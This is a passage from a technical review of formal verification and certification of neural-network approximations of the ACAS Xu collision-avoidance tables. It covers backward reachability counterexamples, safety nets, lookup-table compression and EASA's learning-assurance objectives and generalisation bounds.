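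Bak and Tran tried to prove that the networks prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at all the speeds and angles they were trained for. They made the conditions as easy as possible by assuming perfect sensors and an ownship that obeys every advisory immediately and exactly. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A failure under these conditions couldn't be caused by a bad measurement or a slow pilot.

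Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

There are infinitely many such encounters, so Bak and Tran changed the system slightly. Before a network runs, their program rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. With a position grid of 500 feet, for example, the network receives the same value, 10,250 feet, for every intruder between 10,000 and 10,500 feet ahead. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the program can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons. The method works for networks of any size or type.

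The program then searches backwards from the collisions, a method called backward reachability:

1. Choose a small group of collision states, such as those with the ownship in one grid square near the intruder, in one band of speeds and headings, just after a "strong right" advisory.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for a strong right turn to bring them there.
3. Find the grid cells that overlap those earlier positions and run the network on each. Keep the cells where it orders "strong right". From the others, the aircraft would have gone somewhere else. Do this with each of the five networks that might have been in use.
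4. Repeat from the cells that remain.

If no cells remain, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search reaches a cell beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can get from a permitted start to a collision. The program then replays that start with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the program has found a genuine counterexample; otherwise, it halves a grid spacing and tries again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

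### Collisions under ideal conditions

The first attempt used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision zone, and there are 11 bands of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. With five previous advisories, and aircraft either at the same altitude or converging vertically, this gives

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 groups of collision states.

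The proof failed because the program found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran describe four such collisions in detail, including two from later searches over narrower speed ranges.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ordered as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 seconds |
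| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 | 1,100 | 61 seconds |
| Fast ownship, altitudes converging | 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 seconds |

The turn into the intruder's path is the most worrying. The intruder is approaching from behind, and from the published starting state the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But when they are 54,540 feet apart, the system commands a weak right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning right until they are 254 feet apart. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can reduce the total number of collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

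They suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision in the first encounter, because the slow ownship needs more time to get away. The starting state suggests instead that the system had enough time but ordered a right turn. If the ownship had made a strong left turn for 30 seconds and then flown straight, it would have stayed more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran consider a jump in the network's input the likely cause of the collision in the slow-intruder encounter. The intruder's direction is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of the range mean directly behind. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind, so the input jumps from one end of the range to the other although the intruder has hardly moved. At the same moment, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right.

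The fast-ownship encounter barely counts as an NMAC, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation. Three of the four intruders also fly near or above 1,145 feet per second (about 780 miles per hour), a speed that Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, note is much faster than a commercial aircraft would typically fly. The other intruder flies at an unremarkable 230 knots.

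### Where the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with only fast ownships. For ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe against intruders of every speed in the range. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and refining the grid led to the fast-ownship encounter in the table.

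The proved range has little practical use because few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second, which is slightly faster than sound at 30,000 feet.

The proof also applies only to the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran consider rounding attractive for certification because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. They expect it to reduce performance only slightly, but did not measure the loss for ACAS Xu.

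A more serious gap is that the program checks for NMACs only once per second. In a head-on encounter at these speeds, the aircraft can close at more than 2,000 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The gap doesn't invalidate the NMACs they found, since those occur at moments the program checked.

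### What simulation had already found

Julian and colleagues had recorded NMACs in simulation from the beginning, so Bak and Tran's formal analysis did not find a problem that simulation had missed. The simulated encounters included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the totals did not show whether the networks or the difficult conditions caused the NMACs. Bak and Tran settled that question for the public version of the networks by removing those conditions.

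They also ran their own simulations under the same ideal conditions as the proof attempt, drawing speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with converging altitudes.

When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters, so an engineer who ran a single batch would almost certainly have learned that the networks were unsafe. When their altitudes converged, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, and a single batch would have had roughly a 93 per cent chance of containing none.

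The backward search was much better at finding failures at unusual speeds.

| Among the collisions found | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 feet per second | 390 feet per second |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 feet per second | 882 feet per second |
| Fastest ownship, converging altitudes | 343 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

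An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous and restricted the system accordingly. The backward search shows that this restriction would not have been enough. This is a real advantage over simulation, but a smaller one than finding a danger that simulation had missed altogether. The simulations were also purely random, and a directed search such as adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on ACAS Xa, might have found some of these failures too.

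*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into eight benchmarks for other researchers and simulated a million encounters for each. The broadest benchmark varies the intruder's position, heading and speed and the ownship's speed. With both aircraft at the same altitude, its collision rate was 8 per million, close to Bak and Tran's 11 per million. When the intruder kept turning at a constant rate instead of flying straight, the collision rate rose to between 411 and 599 per million.

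Sheikhi and Bak believed that the tools of the time could not fully verify the broadest benchmark. Even a more capable tool could not have proved it safe, because they had already found collisions in simulation. A complete analysis would have to determine which starting states are safe.

### Forward proofs for simpler networks

Three years before Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved closed-loop safety for simpler networks. ACAS X was still under development and not publicly available, so they built two open-source imitations, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. For HorizontalCAS they fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, which left each network with only three inputs.

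Their method works forwards in time. They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory that each of the 40 networks could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They started 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, with the aircraft possibly in any cell, and calculated which cells they could reach one second later under each possible advisory. They repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, 115 seconds after vertical separation was lost. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, and because the set no longer changes, this guarantee has no time limit.

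The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell could come from every point in it, so it overestimates where the aircraft can go. If the overestimate contains no NMAC, the actual networks are safe under the stated assumptions; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With Bak and Tran's backward search, a collision is confirmed once the original networks reproduce it, but a proof of safety covers only the rounded system.

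Bak and Tran tested their method at the same two fixed speeds. They proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on a server, using roughly two processor-hours in total, even though these networks have twice as many neurons per layer as the HorizontalCAS networks. Rounding greatly reduces the computation, but the resulting proof covers the rounded networks rather than the originals.

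The HorizontalCAS proof assumed exact turn rates and an intruder flying straight, and it failed when Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the turn rates slightly. They then trained new networks that alert more often and remain provably safe when turn rates vary by 0.2 degrees per second. Initial attempts to prove safety with both aircraft at the same speed also failed. The method can never succeed when the intruder is as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship into a collision.

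With position errors of up to 5 per cent, ReluVal took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed again. In many cells, the networks could output either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory. The proof therefore could not rule out the advisories alternating between left and right until the aircraft collided.

VerticalCAS tolerated more variation. Against an intruder in level flight, the proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. But with a three-second pilot delay, the analysis again showed possible collisions. These can occur when the system orders a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier order to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder and the system orders a climb, but the pilot, responding late, begins the descent. The failed proof led the designers to add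 a rule against a second reversal, which removed these collisions.

### Two tools on ten encounters

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed ten encounters in detail, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtakes the other. They used the five original ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude, without rounding, and compared two verification tools, NNV and nnenum. Both tools follow a set of possible positions forward in time and split it whenever the networks could give different advisories.

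NNV and nnenum both proved all ten encounters safe, but they covered different ranges of starting positions. In nine encounters, NNV allowed the ownship to start up to 100 feet from its nominal position in each direction. In the tenth, where the intruder approaches from directly behind, NNV ran out of memory unless the researchers varied the starting position in only one direction. nnenum allowed up to 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Splitting the sets takes a lot of computation at first, but the smaller sets are less likely to need splitting later.

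These proofs are consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found. Each proof fixes the speeds and initial headings and covers an area of at most 10,000 by 400 feet, while the circle where intruders come into range has a circumference of about 380,000 feet. The system also issued an advisory every two seconds in these tests instead of every second. The proofs are useful for comparing tools but provide little evidence about safety across the operating range.

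### Using the safe regions again

An engineer can also get a closed-loop result from the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved for ACAS Xa, by checking that each of a network's advisories keeps to its safe region. This avoids analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the regions' curved boundaries with straight lines so that Reluplex could use them. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks for an imitation of the vertical system.

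Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method that handles the curves exactly. It uses straight-line approximations to find possible violations, then checks each one against the original curve. They applied it to vertical networks with intruders in level flight. They left out "clear of conflict" advisories and treated each of the other eight previous advisories as a separate case.

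Against intruders in level flight, the networks were proved safe, with no time limit, when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took less than half an hour. The other six cases were unsafe, and the program listed every region of failure, between 5,259 and 49,428 per case. In one example, the pilot has been ordered to climb, the network reverses the order to a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. A limited check of climbing or descending intruders also found failures in the two cases that were safe against level intruders.

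This result does not contradict the VerticalCAS proof, because the two studies used different networks and different starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer started before the system had issued any advisory. Teuber and colleagues included every state from which safety was still possible, and the networks might never steer the aircraft into some of those states. Designers can still use the list of failures to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

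Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of verification or relax its assumptions. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* concentrates on the critical states, where the choice of advisory determines whether the aircraft will be safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a model of VerticalCAS in which the aircraft's motion is partly random, so the guarantee is a probability instead of a yes or no. This is closer to how the airworthiness rules treat rare failures.

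Closed-loop verification is still difficult for large networks and complicated motion. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) notes that no tool had yet solved a standard benchmark in which a network docks a spacecraft. Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a comparison of methods for collision avoidance had found none that was both complete and scalable. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still included only open-loop properties for ACAS Xu.

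### An early prototype under ideal conditions

Supporters of ACAS Xu can reply that the collisions are not direct evidence about the standardised system, which uses tables and is much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specifications of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu have up to 10,000 times as many states as the tables for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Bak and Tran also ran the networks alone, without the weighted states from the tracking software or the online costs, both of which can change an advisory. Their networks differed slightly from those that Julian and colleagues describe, with 50 neurons per layer instead of 45.

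The reply is correct but incomplete. Bak and Tran do not report running the lookup table on the same encounters, so their results cannot show which collisions come from the compression and which the table would also have produced. The slow-intruder collision probably comes from the compression, since a table can store the same scores for −180 and 180 degrees. The wrong turn in the first encounter could come from either the compression or the table.

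However, the ideal conditions make a proof weaker and a counterexample stronger, because a real aircraft would also have to cope with noise, delay and intruders that turn. Anyone proposing to certify these networks would have to show that the rest of the system prevents the collisions, and online costs might prevent some of them. The backward search could help to check this. It only has to run the controller on a finite list of inputs, so in principle it would also work on the standard tables, though the weighted states would make that list much longer.

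## Correcting the network with a table wherever the two disagree

The collisions that Bak and Tran found came from networks with nothing to correct them. An engineer who still has the original table can compare it with the network before flight and save the table's answers for the inputs the network gets wrong. The aircraft carries both the network and these saved answers, known as a safety net, and checks the safety net first.

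### Eight entries and one error

Suppose a table has a single input, the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet. A network has learned to output a turn command when that distance is below 3,500 feet, which is wrong for one entry in the table.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
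| Network | Turn | Turn | Turn | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Stored answer | – | – | – | Turn | – | – | – | – |

In flight, a short conventional program checks for a stored answer and runs the network only if there is none. The combined system matches the table at all eight distances, and the aircraft stores one rule and one entry instead of eight entries. The system would still match the table if the network were wrong at every distance, but the safety net would then contain the whole table and save no storage.

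The example doesn't settle what happens at 3,700 feet, a distance for which the table has no entry. The entries on either side are both turns, but the network outputs "clear". The two main studies of safety nets handle this case differently.

### Checking whole boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, checked the spaces between the table's entries. In the example, they would treat the range from 3,000 to 4,000 feet as one box. The entries at both ends are turns, but the network doesn't output a turn everywhere in the box, so the box fails the check and the system uses the safety net throughout it.

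The 304,000 real boxes had three dimensions, which were the intruder's distance, direction and heading. For each box, the team had to show that every advisory the network could give inside it was one the table gave at one of its corners. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast abstract analysis that bounds the network's scores over a whole box. It either confirms a box or leaves it undecided. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the undecided boxes. DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour per network design, and the exact solvers took two days or more.

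The two selected designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases, and the stored answers took up less than 200 kilobytes.

This check is weaker near the boundaries between advisories. In the boxes with a single advisory, about 87 per cent of the total, the network has to match it exactly. In a box with "strong left" at some corners and "strong right" at others, the network may give either anywhere inside. It can even give the wrong advisory at a corner if the neighbouring boxes are mixed in the same way. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks could alternate between left and right turns at these boundaries.

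The check also covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The team argued that this is usually the worst case, since slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. But none of the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe involved speeds close to these. The standard tables have 12 values for each speed, which gives 11 intervals, so covering every combination would take 11 × 11 = 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need at least eight months, though many computers could share the work.

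### The argument for an authority

The standard contains the table, so "give the same advisory as the table" is a complete requirement that an engineer can check for any entry. Damour and colleagues used this requirement to build a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. One claim is that the team has found every situation in which the network is unreliable, and the box checks support it. Another is that the stored answers deal with those situations, which depends on the design of the switch.

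They also ran the hybrid and the original table through the same simulated encounters, because they thought the opacity of the networks could leave an authority unconvinced even though the hybrid matched a standardised table.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into reusable patterns in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. They fitted the patterns to the machine learning standard that EUROCAE and SAE were drafting, and warned that they were freely interpreting an unfinished text. Several of them had worked on the 2021 study, so largely the same people produced the design and the case for accepting it.

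### Running the network on every input

Bak and Tran used rounding to analyse whole encounters, but it also offers a simpler way to compare a network with a table. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the network can be run on all of them as an alternative to sampling or proof.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input to the nearest value in the table. They trained two networks on an open-source imitation of the ACAS Xu table with 860,672 grid points. Running the larger network on every point took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check just property 9 from the Reluplex study on the same network. Only 60 grid points meet the conditions of that property, and checking them alone took 0.002 seconds.

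An engineer can run this check on the aircraft's own computer, which removes the doubt about floating-point arithmetic in the Reluplex proofs. But each additional input multiplies the number of points to check, and an image has thousands of inputs. Even a network with ten inputs of 40 values each has about 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take more than 300 years to check at a million per second.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built their safety nets this way in 2026. They used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source imitations of ACAS X, and stored the table's advisory for every grid point where a network's advisory was wrong. For comparison, the last row of the table below gives the space needed to list the correct advisory for every grid point in order, at one byte each.

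| | HorizontalCAS (turns) | VerticalCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored answers | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of all advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

They trained each network on all of its grid points and measured it on the same ones, because the aim is for the network to memorise them. This would be a serious mistake in ordinary machine learning, where a network can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones.

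### What "by construction" covers

EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a statistical limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to measure it. These bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that with a safety net the gap is exactly zero, because the check has already covered every input. They also argue that the safety net meets EASA's objectives for requirements-based verification by construction, whatever the quality of the network.

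This is right on the grid, and it is a stronger result than any test set could give. It also means an authority need not trust the training, since the comparison with the table would expose any mistake in it. The applicant would have to repeat the comparison on the avionics computer, where floating-point differences could reverse two nearly equal scores, but this should be quick.

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, though, so Christensen and colleagues round each live input to the nearest one. At 3,700 feet, the system in the example would use the stored answer for 4,000 feet and order a turn. Their guarantee covers the grid points, and the rounding determines the system's output between them.

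The rounding is coarse in places. HorizontalCAS spaces its directions 9 degrees apart, so a rounded direction can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At 40,000 feet, that error moves the intruder sideways by more than 3,000 feet. Beyond 40,000 feet, the grid points are 8,000 feet apart. The original software blends the scores of neighbouring entries to smooth out these steps, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from it.

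It is unclear how much the rounding matters. Jia and Rinard consider it acceptable because earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues used the nearest table entry and produced effective advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu itself as using the nearest entry. If so, rounding to the same grid would change nothing. If the approved system instead interpolates between entries, the applicant has shown exact agreement with a different system and would need new encounter simulations to show that the difference is harmless, because the zero generalisation gap does not show this.

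Control engineers have another way to cover the gaps. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast an output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network is within 0.1 of its reference at every sampled point, and no state is more than 0.05 from a sample. If the network's output can change by at most 2 per unit of input and the reference by at most 3, the two can differ by no more than

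0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.05 = 0.35

anywhere. They design the original controller to tolerate an error of a chosen size, then train the network to stay within it, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor. It suits outputs that vary smoothly. An advisory jumps from left to right, and even the scores behind it have sudden steps, so the bound would be of little use near the boundaries where collision avoidance most needs it.

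### Does it save memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that they give for a purely table-based version of ACAS X, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for turns. But their safety nets reproduce much smaller tables and return only the best advisory, without the scores. The plain list in the last row gives the same advisories in less space. For turns, the networks alone are larger than the list. The team estimates that a more compact file format would cut the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the list.

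Compression only becomes necessary at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the complete operating range of ACAS Xu at similar spacing would take 1.2 billion grid points per network, about 22,000 times as many as in HorizontalCAS. Checking them would still be feasible, taking about 20 minutes per network at Jia and Rinard's speed. Storage would be harder. If each network were still right at 99.65 per cent of its points, the correct answers for the other 4.2 million would have to be stored. With five inputs, the compact format would need 21 bytes for each answer, or 88 megabytes per network. Six networks would fill the 512-megabyte flight management computer that the team uses as its benchmark, and HorizontalCAS has 40. Christensen and colleagues say that their sizes are not estimates for a certified system.

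Boniol and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the network. They start from the five operational ACAS Xu turn tables, each with nearly 90 million states. They write each state as 30 binary digits and build a decision diagram, which reads the digits one at a time and follows a branch for each. When two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This happens very often because neighbouring states usually share an advisory. Each table shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The team checked the resulting program against every table entry. By their figures, a network with its safety net takes at least 65 megabytes per table.

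If these figures hold up, a learned component is not the best way to compress this table. But the diagrams, like Christensen and colleagues' safety nets, return only the winning advisory. ACAS Xu also needs the scores, which it combines when there are several intruders and averages when it is unsure of an intruder's position. Damour and colleagues kept the scores but checked only the advisories.

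Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the public ACAS Xu networks with the operational tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it is a turn. Julian and colleagues had measured 90 to 94 per cent agreement on turns, but against an earlier, smaller table, so changes to the table probably explain part of the gap. Still, a high average can hide many errors in the states that require a turn, and a safety net would have to correct the network most often during real conflicts.

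### Agreeing with a table that has faults

A safety net corrects the network where it departs from the table, but it preserves the table's own mistakes. The work of Boniol and colleagues contains examples of both. They checked the ten Reluplex properties on the operational tables, for every previous advisory. One of the networks had violated property 8, and the Reluplex team treated that violation as the only real fault. The tables satisfy property 8, so a safety net built on them would have removed the fault, at least for rounded inputs.

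But the tables violate other properties. They sometimes give a strong turn after a weak advisory when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. They do not always give a strong right turn when an intruder is very near and approaching from the left. The fault may lie in the properties rather than the advisories, as the team found with property 2. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the written properties should count as the correct behaviour. Using a safety net means treating the tables as correct, on the strength of whatever simulations and reviews originally supported them. Jeannin and colleagues found billions of entries in an ACAS Xa prototype that conflicted with their theorem, and a perfect safety net would have reproduced them all.

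Requiring the network to match the table exactly also gives up any improvement over the table. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because it varies smoothly between the grid points. An applicant might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a requirement that an engineer can check completely.

### Components with nothing to copy

Pagetti (2022) explains in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* that ACAS Xu was the starting point because it is the "simplest situation", a substitute model with a "golden truth" to copy. Pagetti worked on both the 2021 design and the certification argument.

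Components that estimate braking distance and structural load, which slides from Airbus mention, are in a similar position. Engineers have physics models for these estimates that the authorities have validated but that are too slow or too large to run on board. An engineer can run such a model on the ground for any input and compare its output with the network's. The inputs do not come as a ready-made grid, so the engineer would have to choose one and justify the rounding, or bound the error between the points as Alsmeier and colleagues do.

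No such model exists for a camera used to find a runway. A safety net can store only answers that somebody already has, and while people can label the runway in a few thousand pictures, nobody can list the correct answer for every picture the camera might take.

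## EASA's learning assurance: what evidence Europe asks for

The developers of a runway camera have no table of correct answers, so they need other evidence that their network will work on pictures it was not trained on. EASA has published its expectations in concept papers since December 2021. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (2024), gives the applicant numbered objectives and, for many of them, the evidence EASA expects to accept.

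The objectives are not law. EASA calls them a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and words them as things the applicant "should" do. However, EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its early concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the general rules do not fully cover.

### Authority and severity

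EASA sorts applications by how much authority the user gives the system. At Level 1 (assistance), the system informs or advises, and the user decides and acts. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can choose and carry out actions, while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the system has full authority, and a human monitors it remotely or not at all.

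For example, a program that suggests the next radio frequency is a Level 1 application if the pilot tunes the radio. If the program tunes the radio and the pilot can change it back, the program is Level 2. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

These numbers are separate from the design assurance levels, which run from A to E. A Level 1 system that advises a pilot may still need a demanding assurance level if following wrong advice could cause a crash. EASA adjusts its objectives to both scales.

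### The W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be sufficiently robust. EASA calls this component an AI/ML constituent, which includes the trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

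Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V ends with a trained and tested model. In the second, engineers turn that model into software for the aircraft and test it again.

1. **Requirements.** Engineers write requirements for the constituent and for the quality of its data. They also define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the constituent is meant to work.
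2. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean the data, then divide it into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, they choose the type of model, the training method and the acceptable scores.
4. **Training.** They train models and compare them on the validation set until one performs well enough.
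5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the chosen model on the test set and check its stability and robustness.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the avionics computer. EASA calls the converted version the inference model.
7. **Inference model verification.** They test the converted model and integrate it with the rest of the constituent.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data and the verification work were adequate. Ordinary system-level verification follows.

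If the model fails at the fifth stage, the engineers go back and change the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the test results have influenced the next model. EASA does not yet accept a component that keeps learning in service.

The objectives below bear most directly on testing and proof. The letters stand for data management (DM), learning management (LM) and implementation (IMP).

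| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout | Counts of data across the ODD, statistical tests, expert review |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Give a numerical generalisation bound, then check it | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test set | Test results, fed back into the safety assessment |
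| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Requirements-based tests that cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the training method | The effect of changes to the training data or the starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Test cases with disturbed inputs |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, possibly formal methods |
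| IMP-04 | Identify each conversion of the model and validate its effect | Comparison of behaviour before and after |

None of these objectives requires a proof. Among those for the trained model, EASA names formal methods only under LM-13, as a promising option.

### Showing that the data is complete

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's next concept paper, explains that the ODD can partly substitute for traceability. An engineer can at least show that an output occurred under conditions the component was designed for, but this only helps if the engineer has data for all of those conditions.

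Under DM-07, EASA distinguishes completeness from representativeness. A complete data set covers the whole ODD, and a representative one has the same mix of conditions as real operation. A set with one foggy landing for every clear one may cover the weather well, but it is not representative of an airport where fog is rare.

One way EASA suggests checking completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and count the data points in each box. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, and an engineer can look for empty ones. Fourteen parameters give 100 trillion, and almost all will be empty however much data the company collects. Some empty boxes describe flight conditions that cannot occur, so an expert also has to decide which gaps matter.

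*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle. Two objectives it cites, DM-08 and LM-16, require the applicant to show that verification is complete across every dimension of the ODD. This is even harder for images, since EASA itself says that nobody can codify every possible background.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The contractors, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, reviewed more than 80 references and tried the most suitable methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and copying the ACAS Xu tables. They identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness,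 but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. They called all the methods "fuzzy" in what they reveal and dependent on rigorous expert analysis, though useful for organising an assessment.

Much of conventional certification already relies on expert judgement, and an authority can work with it. But several later objectives depend on DM-07. EASA calls complete and representative data a prerequisite for a generalisation bound, so a bound that looks precise may depend on an imprecise judgement about the data.

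### What a generalisation bound costs

A generalisation bound limits the gap between the error rate that developers measured and the error rate on new data. The limit comes with a confidence level, because an unlucky sample can always mislead. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a model has been fixed before the test and the engineer runs it on n independent samples, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

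2e^(−2nε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the engineer sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(40) ÷ 2ε² ≈ 1.844 ÷ ε².

| Margin ε | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 184 |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 |
| 0.001 | about 1.84 million |
| 0.0001 | about 184 million |

If a network is wrong on 2 per cent of 18,400 test pictures, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is between 1 and 3 per cent. Making that range ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many pictures.

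Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for models that rarely fail. If a model makes no errors on about 30,000 independent samples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.0001. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ in the same way would take about three billion error-free samples.

The samples also have to be independent. EASA wants a test set for a safety-related application to share no data point with the training or validation sets, but this alone does not make the samples independent. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 18,400 of them in about half an hour of one flight, but they provide far less information than pictures from 18,400 separate landings.

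The bound is also an average over the mix of conditions in the test set. If 2 per cent of 18,400 pictures show fog, that is only 368 pictures, and the margin for those alone grows from 1 percentage point to about 7. A network could therefore meet its overall target and still be much worse in fog. If the test set contains no fog, the bound does not apply to fog at all.

### Bounds from theory

EASA would like the applicant to give a bound before the final test, under LM-04, and then check it on the test set, under LM-14. Statistical learning theory provides such bounds from the training data alone. The example that EASA prints is

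gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N].

Here N is the number of training samples, δ is the accepted probability of being wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the chosen type of model can fit.

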